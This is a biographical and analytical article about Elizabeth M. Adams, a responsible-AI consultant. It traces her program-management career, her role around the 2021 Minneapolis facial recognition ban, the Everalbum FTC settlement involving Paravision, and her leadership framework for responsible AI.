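# Elizabeth M. Adams: from technology programs to responsible-AI consulting

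## Early career in technology and the turn to AI ethics, to 2019

Elizabeth M. Adams is an American consultant, teacher and speaker who advises organisations on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. She comes from St. Paul, Minnesota, and spent about two decades managing technology programs in and around Washington, D.C. She then returned to Minnesota and, in 2018, began writing about AI. She later held a Stanford fellowship, then started her own consulting firm and earned a doctorate in business administration.

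Adams came to AI ethics from program management, the job of getting large technology projects planned, paid for and finished. Many of the people who became known for work on AI bias in those years were researchers. Lair (2020), in *12 Black Women in AI Paving the Way for a Better World*, listed Adams beside Timnit Gebru, who took her doctorate at Stanford's AI laboratory, and Joy Buolamwini, whose thesis at MIT uncovered racial and gender bias in commercial AI services. The list also includes a policy analyst and a community organiser. Adams's entry describes her as a "technology integrator" and mentions no research findings. Her background in program management explains a good deal about the kind of AI ethics she went on to practise.

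Most public information about her early career comes from short biographies that event organisers and host institutions publish. They give the same outline, often word for word, and few dates.

### Responsible AI and civic tech

Responsible AI means the practices an organisation uses to try to make its AI systems fair, safe, accountable and open to challenge. Companies often start with a list of principles. Thomson Reuters, the information company where Adams worked before and during the early part of her fellowship, has a fairly typical list, which commits it to meaningful human involvement, fair treatment of people, reliable products, accountability measures and uses of AI that people can understand. The company also says it will use employee data to keep the workplace safe and inclusive and to make sure that employees comply with regulations and company policies. There is no evidence that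 Adams helped to write the list. Such principles state aims, but someone still has to decide who checks a product against them and when.

Adams's answer to that problem is a manager's. In an interview with Grove (2022) for the Pacific Telecommunications Council, an industry association, she called herself a "program/project manager by trade" and said that her view therefore runs across the whole life of an AI system, from the first talk of a business case, through the acquisition and use of data, to the effects on society. She then listed the questions that she thinks an organisation should ask:

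- What is the business case, and which scenarios is the system likely to face?
- Does the organisation have AI ethics principles and practices?
- Whom could the system affect, and how might it change people's ability to thrive?
- How will the organisation reduce the risks?
- Which stakeholders should take part in design and development?

The business case, the risk plan and the list of stakeholders are standard in project management, and Adams extends them to people outside the organisation. In a 2022 talk reported by Biometric Update, she drew another comparison from her working life, saying that "we need to think about responsible AI like we think about cybersecurity". Security is a routine duty with a budget and staff, which makes it a good model for organising responsible AI work. It is a weaker model for measuring results, because people can usually agree that an intruder got in but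 often disagree about what would make a decision fair.

Adams uses the term "civic tech" more broadly than its usual meaning of digital tools that help people use public services or take part in public decisions. She applies it to technology that a city buys or runs to govern and police its residents. Stanford CCSRE's *Elizabeth Adams*, the page for her fellowship project at the Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity, lists predictive analytics in bail algorithms, data from body cameras, facial recognition and video surveillance.

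A bail algorithm shows why she puts such tools under the heading of racial equity. It estimates from past records how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest. If police have patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will have more arrests on file for the same conduct, and the algorithm can give them higher risk scores. No programmer needs to have intended this. (Courts set bail, so a city council has less say over this example than over its own cameras.)

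Adams still uses "civic tech" in its older, hopeful sense. In her abstract for Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Elizabeth Adams* (2020), she describes civic tech as giving people a voice in public decisions, and warns that without public oversight communities face over-policing, weaker data privacy and technology directed by human bias. Her description and her warning are consistent only if residents have a say over police equipment as well as city websites, and she made that the goal of her campaign in Minneapolis.

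### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images to confirm or find a person's identity. It locates the face in a picture, converts it into a list of numbers that represents its features, and measures how close that list is to the lists for other pictures. Two lists count as a match if they are close enough, and someone has to set that threshold. A stricter threshold lets through fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

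One-to-one verification compares a face with a single stored image. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it, and so does an automatic passport gate. The person normally knows about the check and wants to pass it. A common mistake is failing to recognise the right person, which causes some delay and annoyance.

A database search, or one-to-many identification, compares one face with every image in a collection, as when police have a still from a camera and want a name. Even a low error rate can produce false matches when the collection is large. If a comparison between two different people gives a false match with probability *f*, and the database holds *N* images, none of them of the person in the picture, the search produces *N* × *f* false matches on average. If the comparisons are also independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at one in 100,000,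 a search through 100,000 images has about a 63% chance of returning at least one wrong person, and a search through a million images returns about ten false matches on average. If the false match rate is higher for one group of faces, innocent people in that group come up more often, and they may never learn that a search took place.

In *The Rondo Native Reshaping How Minneapolis Thinks About AI*, a profile of Adams in the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder, Johnson presents two well-known MIT figures as error rates for facial recognition. The figures, taken from the ACLU of Minnesota, are 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. But when Buolamwini presented her findings to a US House committee in June 2019, she described the disparities as ones of gender classification. The programs had to judge whether a face belonged to a man or a woman, not identify the person. The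 result is strong evidence that commercial face software worked much worse for some people than for others, but it does not measure how often a police search would name the wrong person.

### Education and credentials

The University of Minnesota's *Elizabeth Adams* lists a bachelor's degree in business management from Bethel University, an MBA in project management from Capella University, and a later doctorate. HR Gazette's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Influence D&I in the Office*, a profile that accompanies a podcast from February 2020, describes her as still completing the MBA. Humantic AI's *Dr. Elizabeth M. Adams*, an aggregator's profile and a weak source by itself, gives compatible dates of 2019–2020 for the degree. Adams had therefore been managing projects for some twenty years before she finished her degree in project management.

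She also holds a graduate certificate in leadership development from Johns Hopkins University and a diversity and inclusion certificate from Cornell University. The Cornell program is a short professional one. *X. Lightfoot Earns Diversity and Inclusion Certificate from Cornell University*, a notice by the law firm Ward and Smith about another graduate, describes four courses over several months, on employee engagement, unconscious bias, diversity at work and an inclusive climate.

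Her professional certifications, as HR Gazette gives them, cover the management and security of technology:

- Project Management Professional, the Project Management Institute's credential for experienced project leaders.
- ITIL version 3, a body of methods for running an organisation's IT services.
- Agile Scrum Master, for leading teams that build software in short cycles.
- Security+, a general cybersecurity certification. Grove's biography of her attributes it to EXIN, an examining body, but the trade association CompTIA issues it.

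The profiles also contain larger errors. HR Gazette's *InnovateWork Presentation by Elizabeth M. Adams PhD, United Nations* lists her as a PhD in its headline, but the biography below describes her as still working on her MBA. Her doctorate is a DBA, a degree for working managers, which she earned in 2024.

### Technology programs in Washington and Minnesota

A program is a group of interdependent projects that an organisation runs together, each with one defined result, such as a new payroll system. The program manager agrees the business case with whoever is paying, divides the work, and gives each part a budget, a schedule and a person responsible for it. She finds out who will use the system and who could block it, keeps a record of risks with a plan for each, and arranges testing and training before the system goes live. She doesn't normally write any of the code. Adams's biographies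 tend to call her a "technology integrator", which suggests particular attention to making a new system work with the ones an organisation already has.

Program management gives someone interested in AI bias a useful but limited view. A program manager sees who attended the early meetings, where the data came from and which objections were set aside to meet the schedule, but measuring how often a model fails, and for whom, takes other skills.

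HR Gazette gives the fullest account of whom she worked for and credits her with more than 25 years of overseeing work in science and technology. It says she led teams of specialists on technology and finance projects for telecommunications companies (Motorola, Sprint and Nextel), manufacturers (General Motors, 3M and ITT), the retailer Best Buy, the mortgage financier Fannie Mae and "several large Intelligence Agencies". It does not date the projects or distinguish employers from clients.

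Generation W, a speaker biography from 2021, and We Are Family Foundation's *Elizabeth Adams*, from the same year, also mention the intelligence work. Both place it in the Washington area over "the last 20 years". Nearly all of that sentence also appears in her two Stanford biographies, which omit the mention of agencies, so the four pages probably derive from one text and count as a single source. None of them names a specific agency or describes a project. Adams later campaigned for public oversight of surveillance, but the biographies do not show whether she had worked on surveillance systems herself.

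AI Speakers Agency's *Elizabeth M. Adams*, a promotional page for event bookers, is the only source for three of her jobs. It lists her as a senior project consultant at Princeton Information, a performance manager at Delta Global Services, and "Senior Director of the Department of Defence" at Sotera Defense Solutions. The last title looks garbled. Sotera was a private contractor, so she was presumably a senior director for its Defense Department business. The page gives neither dates nor an order for the jobs, which are plausible for someone with her certifications.

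Her time at Thomson Reuters is better documented. According to HR Gazette, in February 2020 she worked there on technology integration "at the intersection of Cyber Security, Data Ethics and AI Governance" and advised on AI frameworks. The job is the first in her record to combine her technical background with AI ethics, though her starting date is uncertain. She also co-chaired the company's Black Employee Network, which Thomson Reuters (2024) describes as a forum to foster the inclusion and advancement of Black talent.

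That second interest began before her work on AI. By early 2020 she had served on the boards of the YMCA in North Minneapolis and of Dress for Success and the National Black MBA Association in Washington.

### The turn to AI ethics

Adams described the change to Johnson. About ten years before the profile appeared, around the mid-2010s, she was a technologist in the Washington area and encountered early forms of what people now call AI. "We didn't call it AI then; it was more math and statistics," she said. The remark is believable because much of machine learning consists of fitting a formula to past cases and applying it to new ones, which banks and government offices did long before they called it AI. Her role remains unclear, since a manager can deliver a statistical system without having designed it.

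Adams says she turned to AI ethics after moving back to Minnesota. She grew curious about how ordinary people encountered the technology, including through surveillance, and saw that "it wasn't working for everyone, specifically Black and brown communities". She did not tie this realisation to a particular system or incident. *From Curiosity to Connection*, the abstract of a later talk in Sweden, similarly describes her work as beginning with a personal inquiry into AI bias. Both accounts date from years later, when she had a public career to explain, but her first writings on AI appeared soon enough after the move to support them.

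Adams also presents her work as part of her family's legacy. She is a fifth-generation Minnesotan and grew up in Rondo, a historically Black neighbourhood of St. Paul. She told Johnson that her great-great-grandfather was the city's first Black firefighter and that in the early 1970s her mother founded a newspaper, the Selby Digest, to report on the community and help local merchants reach their customers.

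### First writings on AI, 2018 and 2019

Elizabeth Adams's fellowship page at Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (PACS) lists two blog posts from October 2018, "3 Reasons to Care about AI – For Black Women in Tech" and "5 Ways to Super-Charge Your #TechLife". Going by the titles, she was writing career advice for people like herself and telling Black women in technology not to ignore AI.

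By July 2019 she had turned her attention to the people who run AI teams, and that month she published three articles on LinkedIn: "Diversity & Inclusion Leadership Skills Needed in Artificial Intelligence", "How to Foster Inclusion & Trust in Artificial Intelligence Work Groups" and "3 Ways to Promote Inclusive Decision Making". The titles concern leadership, teams and decisions, which were her own field, rather than data or algorithms.

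In April 2019, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) treated the make-up of the AI workforce and the behaviour of AI systems as connected problems in *Discriminating Systems*, a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University. A week later, Vanian (2019) covered the report for Fortune in *How to Fix Artificial Intelligence’s Diversity Crisis*, which opened with facial recognition that is more likely to fail on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. The reasoning for linking the two problems is that a team whose members all resemble one another may not notice whom its data leaves out, or may never think to test for it. A more varied team still has to run the tests, and its members need enough standing to raise a problem and have colleagues act on it.

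Adams's titles focus on trust and decision-making within groups, which bear on that difficulty. She may have taken some of the material from her course at Cornell. A handout from the program, Cornell University ILR School's *Strategies for Facilitating Inclusion and Trust in Groups*, has almost the same title as her second article, and its first recommendation is to make colleagues depend on one another for their tasks and goals. The resemblance suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, since we know only that she received her Cornell certificate before February 2020. She later reused the title of the third article for a talk to human resources professionals.

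## The Stanford fellowship and the Minneapolis facial recognition ban, 2019 to 2021

Adams took up civic tech in her own city as a Race and Technology Practitioner Fellow at Stanford University. The Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity offered the fellowship with the Digital Civil Society Lab, a Stanford group that studies how digital technology affects civic life. Stanford PACS lists her as a non-resident fellow for 2019–2020 and 2020–2021, but her project page, Stanford CCSRE's *Civic Tech*, gives only 2020. Because the fellowship was non-resident, she could keep living and campaigning in Minneapolis. She was later affiliated with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reportedly for two years from August 2021. Stanford HAI calls her a network affiliate but gives no dates.

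Adams's project was to add technology rules to Minneapolis's Strategic and Racial Equity Action Plan, such as a requirement for transparent design in the city's predictive and surveillance tools. Building on a plan the city had already adopted was a program manager's approach. There is no sign that the city ever amended the plan this way. When the council restricted facial recognition, it put the rules in the part of the city code that governs records and data.

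Adams's work as a fellow consisted mostly of talks. Stanford PACS credits her with a town hall on police surveillance and about 30 other speeches and presentations. It also lists two children's books from May 2021, *Little A.I. and Peety* and *Little Miss Minnesota and Her Six Brothers*, and the short articles she wrote in 2018 and 2019, at least two of which predate the fellowship. The list includes no research papers or draft legislation.

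In the same period, she became a Minneapolis ambassador for the network Women in AI and joined an ethics initiative of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. There she worked on standards for "nudging" (design that steers people's choices) and for emotion AI, which tries to infer feelings. She was also a "key constituent" of the United Nations' 3C Roundtable on AI, one of the discussion groups that followed a UN panel's report on digital cooperation. Stanford PACS does not describe what she contributed to the standards or the roundtable.

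### From surveillance oversight to a facial recognition ban

The city appointed Adams to the Racial Equity Community Advisory Committee. The committee could recommend a policy but not pass one, so a binding rule needed a council member to sponsor it and a coalition to push for it.

The coalition was POSTME, short for Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology and Military Equipment. Adams was a co-founder, according to her biographies. The fullest account of its origins is an interview by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, with Chris, an organiser from the privacy group Restore the Fourth Minnesota. His group had lapsed after the protests over Edward Snowden's revelations and restarted in 2019. It contacted the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and in 2020 the two set up an anti-surveillance coalition with other local organisations.

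POSTME was also the name of the ordinance that the coalition first wanted, an expanded version of a model law called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. Under the model law, elected representatives, rather than the police alone, decide whether the city may use a surveillance tool and under what conditions, and residents get enough information beforehand to support or oppose it. Chris argued for a general framework because technology changes faster than legislators can write a separate law for each device. The framework also suited a coalition divided over the police, which included both abolitionists and people who thought surveillance could be useful.

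The coalition took the idea to Steve Fletcher, a council member who had already worked on surveillance. The first result was a set of nonbinding data privacy principles, which the city adopted in February 2020. According to Smart Cities Dive, they included a promise not to collect data without a reason.

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, the coalition set aside the broad ordinance, which needed agreement from many parties, for a narrower goal that it thought it could reach quickly. Facial recognition was a natural choice because its record of racial bias was well known and, as Vice reported, many people feared that police were using it to identify protesters. Munira Mohamed, a policy associate at the ACLU of Minnesota, told Vice that before that summer it would have been harder to persuade the average middle-aged white resident to support the original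 ordinance.

Fletcher gave notice of the proposal on 2 October 2020, and it had its first reading on 16 October. Two days earlier, Adams gave her HAI seminar on the path toward surveillance oversight ordinances in Minneapolis. She also held a town hall and a "community feedback session" on the same subject during the fellowship years, though Stanford PACS doesn't give their dates.

In January 2021 a council committee passed the proposal along without discussion. Eighteen organisations, including Amnesty International and Black Visions Collective, then signed an open letter supporting it, and supporters sent 31 letters during the public comment period. The Policy and Government Oversight Committee held a hearing and approved the ordinance on 10 February. The full council passed it 13 to 0 on 12 February. The mayor neither signed nor vetoed it, so under the city charter it took effect as if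 he had approved it.

### What the ordinance forbids

*Ordinance No. 2021-006* (Fletcher, 2021) defined facial recognition as an automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person, or captures information about a person, based on the person's face. This definition is wider than the usual one and appears to cover software that guesses someone's sex or mood from a photograph, even if it doesn't identify them.

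The ordinance makes it unlawful for the city, or anyone acting for it, to do any of the following:

- acquire or keep facial recognition technology;
- sign a contract for access to another party's system;
- sign a contract that helps another party develop or improve such technology;
- knowingly request, acquire or use information that comes from it.

The rule against requesting or using results mattered most in practice, because the police had been relying on the county sheriff's system. An employee who receives results by accident does not break the rule, but must stop using them and delete them as far as the law allows.

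The exceptions are mostly for uses that don't involve searching for strangers. City staff may unlock a phone with their own face, use software that blurs faces in footage, and hold as evidence a device that contains facial recognition. The city may use the technology to control entry to workplaces that are closed to the public if employees can opt out. It may also buy a product with built-in facial recognition if it needs the product for something else and can't remove the feature, but the department has to tell the council about the feature and leave it unused.

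A department that wants a further exception has to explain the need, describe the use and submit a plan for monitoring it. The council then holds a public hearing, and may approve the exception only if it finds it consistent with preventing discrimination and promoting privacy, transparency and public trust. A department that gets an exception must report on its use every year. Like the broader ordinance, this procedure requires public information before elected members decide.

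Enforcement is weaker than the prohibitions. An employee who intentionally breaks the rules faces discipline, and the city must delete the data. A resident can ask a court to order compliance, but only after giving the city 30 days to correct the problem. The ordinance creates no right to damages. It bars improperly obtained information from proceedings under the city's jurisdiction, but criminal trials take place in state courts, so that bar would not by itself keep a facial recognition match out of a criminal trial.

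### The evidence behind the ban

The local evidence was about secrecy as much as accuracy. In 2018 a police spokesperson told the Star Tribune that the department had no plans to use facial recognition. But the newspaper reported in January 2021 that, according to county records, Minneapolis police had used the sheriff's system 237 times between 1 October 2015 and 28 September 2020, a little under once a week. It noted that police in other big cities used such tools far more. Still, use of the county system was rising. Agencies of all kinds had run nearly 1,000 searches through it since 2018, more than half of them in the first nine months of 2020.

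The 237 searches show that the department used facial recognition after denying that it planned to. The reports don't include how many of the searches led to an arrest, a conviction or the wrong person, so it is unclear from them whether the searches did more good than harm.

Campaigners who argued that facial recognition was inaccurate relied on the MIT figures, which come from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. ACLU of Minnesota cited them in a statement about wrongful arrest, although they measure errors in classifying gender, not in identifying people. The Minnesota Daily reported that darker-skinned women were "nearly 35% more likely" to be misidentified, but the study's 34.7% was an error rate for darker-skinned women, about 43 times the 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, but not from Cognitec, Hennepin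 County's supplier.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, tests identification itself. In its 2019 study of 189 algorithms, many produced false matches in one-to-one comparisons 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In database searches, false matches were more common for Black women, although some of the most accurate programs showed no such gap. In NIST's later tests, the best programs make far fewer errors than those of 2018, so the MIT figures are also out of date. NIST's results supported the campaigners' concern about unequal false matches better than the figures they quoted did.

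Mohamed also argued that police use surveillance tools disproportionately against communities of colour, a concern that doesn't depend on error rates. The design of the county system somewhat supports her argument. The system searches only booking photographs, so it can falsely match only people whom police have booked before. Heavier policing of a neighbourhood therefore skews these searches much as it skews bail algorithms, even when the software is equally accurate for every face.

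### Objections and loopholes

Police Chief Medaria Arradondo objected mainly to the process. In a statement quoted in Star Tribune's *Minneapolis passes restrictive ban on facial recognition use by police, others* (2021), he said that the council had drafted and approved the ban without his feedback, and that careful study could have found a way to use the technology within privacy law. Mohamed replied that the ACLU had raised the matter at its quarterly meetings with him and the City Attorney's Office. Both accounts can be true, since the chief could have heard about the issue at those meetings without helping to write the ban. Earlier that winter, a police spokesman had said the chief would review the language once it was final.

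Axios' *Minneapolis bans police from using facial recognition tech* quotes Drake Jamali of the Security Industry Association, which represents manufacturers. He told the hearing that the technology helped to solve hate crimes and cold cases and had helped rescue more than 15,000 children from sex trafficking in a couple of years. Those results didn't come from Minneapolis, and Axios gives no source for the number. Chris Weyland, a cybersecurity consultant and POSTME organiser, answered that the software had racial biases that were hard to find and remove, and that it wasn't ready for use.

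A later local case better illustrates what the police lost. American Police Beat (2023) described a county search for a suspected car thief that returned several possible matches. Three were mugshots of the same man, and in one he wore the same clothes as in a pawnshop camera recording. The analyst still called the result a lead, not an identification. A search like this can save an investigator considerable work, but the ordinance forbids Minneapolis police to ask for one unless the council grants an exception.

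Other critics doubted that the ban would hold. Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police* cited findings that police in six of 17 cities with restrictions could still get access to the technology, usually through clauses that let them use state, federal or private systems. On paper, Minneapolis prevented this by prohibiting police from requesting results from such systems or using them. Tony Webster, the journalist whose lawsuit had exposed the sheriff's system in 2016, suspected that a "wink wink" relationship could survive through informal intelligence sharing.

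The sheriff's current policy makes such sharing harder to excuse. *Written Testimony on HF3661* includes the policy, dated July 2023, along with a letter by Decker (2026). The policy requires that everyone who receives a result be warned that the match is only a lead, and it requires investigators to record their use of the technology. A Minneapolis officer who received a result through official channels would therefore know where it came from and would have to discard it. An officer who heard a name in conversation might get no warning and could use the name without knowingly breaking the ordinance.

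### What happened after 2021

The ban appears to still be in force in 2026. The ordinance has no expiry date, and there is no report that the council has repealed it. Virginia, by contrast, adopted a ban in 2021 and abandoned it the next year.

The ordinance still applies only to the city government. The sheriff's office continued to run searches for other agencies, and over 100 police agencies made more than 1,695 requests between January 2019 and October 2022. The ordinance also does not cover federal agents. Decker, who directs policy at the Immigrant Law Center of Minnesota, wrote that reporting and lawsuits indicated that the federal government was using a facial recognition phone app during immigration enforcement.

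A state law could cover the sheriff, and campaigners have tried to pass one. On 3 March 2026 a Minnesota House committee split along party lines and failed to approve a ban on government use of facial recognition (Minnesota House, *Government prohibition on using facial recognition technology rejected by judiciary committee*, 2026). Spencer Bakke of the sheriff's office told the committee that an outright ban would deprive victims of the technology's benefits, and that his office never treated a match as probable cause for arrest. The ACLU of Minnesota lists the bill among its priorities in its *2026 Legislative Session Report* (2026), but plans to focus its 2027 surveillance campaign on licence-plate readers.

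The broader oversight ordinance, the coalition's original aim, does not seem to have passed. Restore the Fourth Minnesota was still seeking it after the facial recognition vote in 2021. Five years later, the council was still debating police technology contract by contract. In July 2026 it considered a free 75-day trial, in one ward, of drones that would fly to emergency calls. Stern (2026), in *40 Speak Out, Zero in Favor*, counted 40 residents who spoke against the plan at a hearing and none who spoke for it. She also reported that the police already had 29 drones and had flown more than 640 missions since autumn 2022. The contract failed on a 6–6 vote, according to Canizares (2026), in *Minneapolis Drone Contract Fails in 6-6 Council Vote*.

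Residents got a hearing and a decision by elected members in that case, but a standing ordinance would guarantee both for every new tool. In October 2026, *Twin Cities Panel Warns Surveillance and AI Are Outpacing Oversight* (Combs, 2026) reported that a council member, a state representative and lawyers from the ACLU and EFF had warned that surveillance and AI were advancing faster than local laws.

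### Adams's part in the ban

Speaker biographies of Adams say her leadership led to the ban. Stanford PACS says she contributed to it, and Ground News' *Elizabeth Adams AI Ethics Minneapolis Advocate*, a summary of the Spokesman-Recorder profile, credits her with "helping".

Coverage from the time credits other people with the leading roles. The Star Tribune names Weyland and Sarvesh Ramprakash as POSTME organisers and says Weyland worked on the draft ordinance. The Minnesota Daily credits Fletcher with leading the effort, with support from the ACLU. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for limits on federal power, says Mohamed led the coalition. Adams does not appear in the Star Tribune's two reports, the Minnesota Daily's article or EFF's interview.

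That absence doesn't mean she was uninvolved. Reporters tend to quote a campaign's spokespeople, and Stanford PACS describes her as someone who tries to get into the back rooms so that others can be out front. Her HAI seminar is the best evidence of her involvement, because she presented the campaign there in public four months before the vote, when nobody could know that it would succeed. Together with the town hall and her committee seat, the seminar supports a claim that she helped to inform residents and build the case for oversight, but not that she led the campaign or wrote the law.

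Stanford PACS also credits her with contributing to "the creation of procedures for public oversight of technology purchases by local government". This may refer to the narrower procedure in the facial recognition ordinance, which requires a department to go through a public hearing to get an exception. If it refers to the broad ordinance, the claim is hard to reconcile with the coalition's continuing efforts to get that ordinance passed.

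Adams does not seem to have opposed facial recognition in every form. One of the fellowship talks on her Stanford page has "Mitigating Bias to Get It Right" in its title, and she later accepted an appointment with Paravision, which develops the technology.

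## EMA Advisory Services, Paravision and doctoral research, 2021 to 2025

In January 2021, during the Minneapolis campaign and about a month before the council voted for the ban, the San Francisco facial recognition developer Paravision named Adams its chief AI ethics advisor. By spring 2022 she was also running her own consulting firm and studying for a doctorate at Pepperdine University in California.

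### EMA Advisory Services

Adams probably founded EMA Advisory Services in 2021 or early 2022, though no source gives the year. Paravision didn't mention the firm when it announced her appointment, and Biometric Update identified her as its chief executive in April 2022. She had already used the initials in 2020, when she launched her children's books under the name EMA Books. Her reasons for starting the firm are also unclear. The episode notes of the podcast Conversations on Applied AI list its launch together with community engagement, which suggests it grew out of her civic work.

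The firm sells advice and training on how to lead responsible AI work. Adams was listed as a "Fractional Chief AI Culture Officer" in her 2024 biography for the SXSW conference. A fractional executive works part-time for a company that doesn't need, or can't afford, a full-time one. According to a more recent Generation W biography, she works with senior leaders and boards on high-stakes AI decisions.

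Johnson describes Adams's clients as Fortune 500 companies and other organisations, and AI Speakers Agency adds government bodies, but neither names a client. The agency also says her research led to new industry standards and the creation of AI ethics boards, without naming any.

The firm's publicity claims an 80% participation rate for her training, which is hard to interpret without knowing who was invited and whether they had to attend. That rate would be good for an optional session, but it would mean that a fifth of employees missed a required one. According to her profiles, she has also taught more than 7,000 leaders, including audiences at her presentations and lectures. Neither figure measures whether anyone built or used AI differently afterwards.

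### The Paravision appointment

Paravision wanted Adams to make its whole workforce more aware of ethical issues and to lead "the next phase of tech inclusion for the company". She would bring a process called Ethical Tech Design, which the company promised to build into product development, its work with partners and the deployment of its systems. Paravision didn't explain the steps or say whether Adams could delay a product or stop a sale.

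The company cited her Stanford fellowship and her influence on policy in Minneapolis, and it quoted praise from Daniel Ho, an associate director of Stanford HAI. It also said she had led technology projects for the Department of Defense and the Defense Intelligence Agency. HR Gazette's earlier profile had mentioned work for intelligence agencies without naming any.

Paravision presented its AI principles along with the appointment. A report that Paravision later sent to a federal regulator describes them in detail, under the headings "Ethically Trained" and "Conscientiously Sold". On training, the company promised to:

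- use images of people of different genders, ages and ethnicities;
- check the licences of public datasets and require consent for images that it buys;
- test its models for weaknesses and correct them.

On sales, it promised to:

- sell only models that meet its standards of quality;
- refuse business in certain countries, using a list informed by the US State Department and human rights organisations;
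- refuse uses intended to discriminate against a protected group;
- sell to police, defence and intelligence agencies only in the United States, its close allies and other democracies, and only when it believes that enough law or process governs the use;
- forbid the use of its technology in lethal autonomous weapons.

The rule on police sales matters most for a campaigner like Adams. It calls for proper training of users and human review before any consequential decision, which are safeguards against treating a match as proof. But Paravision judges whether an agency's rules are good enough, and its summary of the principles includes no outside check. The rule on discrimination covers only intended discrimination. Only the promises about training and testing address unequal error rates, which can arise without intent.

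Adams probably had little to do with writing the principles. Paravision told the regulator that it had published them in August 2020, five months before it appointed her, although it presented them as new in its January announcement. Paravision's product chief, Joey Pritikin, told FindBiometrics that they had been "in the works for several months" (*Paravision Appoints Ethics Advisor, Publishes 'AI Principles' for Face Biometrics*).

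### The Everalbum case

Paravision was then a brand of Everalbum, Inc., which had run a photo storage app called Ever. On 11 January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed settlement with Everalbum over its use of customers' photos.

The FTC's complaint concerned a feature called "Friends", which Everalbum launched in February 2017 to group users' photos by the faces in them. From July 2018 the company told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on. But until April 2019, according to the FTC, the feature ran automatically for everyone outside Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union, and those users could not turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

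The FTC's allegation most relevant to Paravision was that, between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public images to make four datasets. It used one of these to develop the facial recognition it sold to businesses, first as Ever AI and then as Paravision. The FTC said the company did not share users' photos or personal information with those customers.

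The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, face data from users who had not given express consent, and any model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep what it had gained from the data. JOLT Digest's *Everalbum, Inc* called the case the FTC's first settlement over the misuse of facial recognition.

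The commissioners approved the proposal 5 to 0. Commissioner Chopra (2021) wrote separately that facial recognition was "fundamentally flawed" and that he supported moratoria or other severe limits on its use. The FTC (2021) finalized the settlement in May. Everalbum changed its legal name to Paravision, Inc. that September.

Paravision told the FTC, in a report that includes records up to May 2022, that it had shut down Ever in September 2020 and deleted what the settlement required. It also said that the technology it was selling had not been trained on data from Ever. This is compatible with the FTC's complaint if Paravision had replaced its older models by then.

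A company has to agree to a settlement like this before the FTC announces it, so Paravision very likely knew about the case when it recruited Adams. Its announcement of her appointment did not mention the case, although Biometric Update's *Paravision answers face biometrics ethics concerns with AI Principles* did. It is not known what the company told her. Paravision later listed both her appointment and the principles in its report to the FTC when describing how it did business.

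### Campaigner and vendor's advisor

Adams spoke about AI vendors at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota on 7 April 2022. According to Biometric Update, she said that POSTME was a response to the growing use of AI in the city and was not about banning things. She said she had learned that the city was using software from a vendor that did not care about AI ethics, which showed her why regulation was necessary. If it were left to the industry, she said, "we may not get safe technology or technology that's unbiased".

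Her remark about bans is more consistent with the broad oversight ordinance POSTME first wanted than with the ban the coalition won. Adams later told Johnson that "the technology just wasn't ready", and that people need to agree on a tool's purpose, the need for it and the rules for using it. If she thought facial recognition was unready rather than wrong in principle, she could support a ban in Minneapolis and help a vendor improve its product without contradicting herself.

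Working with a vendor also gave her a chance to raise problems before its software reached a customer. Unlike a city, which sees the finished product, an advisor may be able to ask where the training images came from or which police departments want to buy it. Any improvement could benefit people everywhere the company does business.

But her title was useful to Paravision whether or not it took her advice, because the company could point to a Stanford fellow and racial equity advocate while the FTC was accusing it of deceiving the public. An advisor may also find it harder to criticise a company in public, or to conclude that nobody should sell its product to the police. Chopra, a senior regulator, came close to that position in a statement the same month.

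There is no sign that Paravision influenced her campaign. The ban shut Paravision and its competitors out of the Minneapolis city government, and the county's system came from another supplier. Adams didn't hide the role, which her 2021 Generation W biography mentions just before the ban. It is less clear whether she changed anything at the company, since neither she nor Paravision appears to have described a product or sale that her advice altered.

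Companies can also get ethics advice from people with less of a stake in the answer. Northeastern University's AI Ethics Advisory Board offers what it calls "conflict-free" guidance from more than 40 experts. Using a board avoids tying one person's reputation to one vendor, although the company still decides when to consult it.

It isn't clear when Adams left Paravision. Grove still listed the role in November 2022, but her SXSW biography of March 2024 omitted it. AI Speakers Agency presents it as current in a profile that mentions a 2024 talk, so either she stayed longer or the agency kept an old title. Grove also listed her as the volunteer global chief AI culture and ethics officer of Women in AI, building a team and a program for 8,000 women. The agency describes that post in the past tense.

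### Leadership of Responsible AI

Adams calls her framework Leadership of Responsible AI. She defined it for Grove as "a shared leadership function between technical and non-technical leaders" who adopt procedures for putting responsible AI into practice, build their staff's skills, and write documents to guide how the organisation designs its systems.

Adams favors sharing the work because many departments shape an AI product. At St. Thomas, she pointed out that people outside the technical team approve the budget, assign the staff, write the marketing and train the users. Each of them has a chance to notice a problem and object. "It's not just a technical problem," she said, according to the University of St. Thomas' *Ethics Leader Pushes for More Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022). She praised Microsoft and Salesforce for involving their whole workforces.

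She sees trust as the main benefit. Employees need to trust that the systems they work on are ethical and to know how automation will affect their jobs. Customers need to trust the results, especially when a system makes decisions about them. Shareholders need to trust that the business is legal, can operate without interruption and will stay competitive.

An airline could, for example, apply her questions to a chatbot that handles customers' fare enquiries. The business case might be shorter waiting times and fewer calls. The airline would need to measure whether the chatbot solved customers' problems, since quick but wrong answers can also reduce calls.

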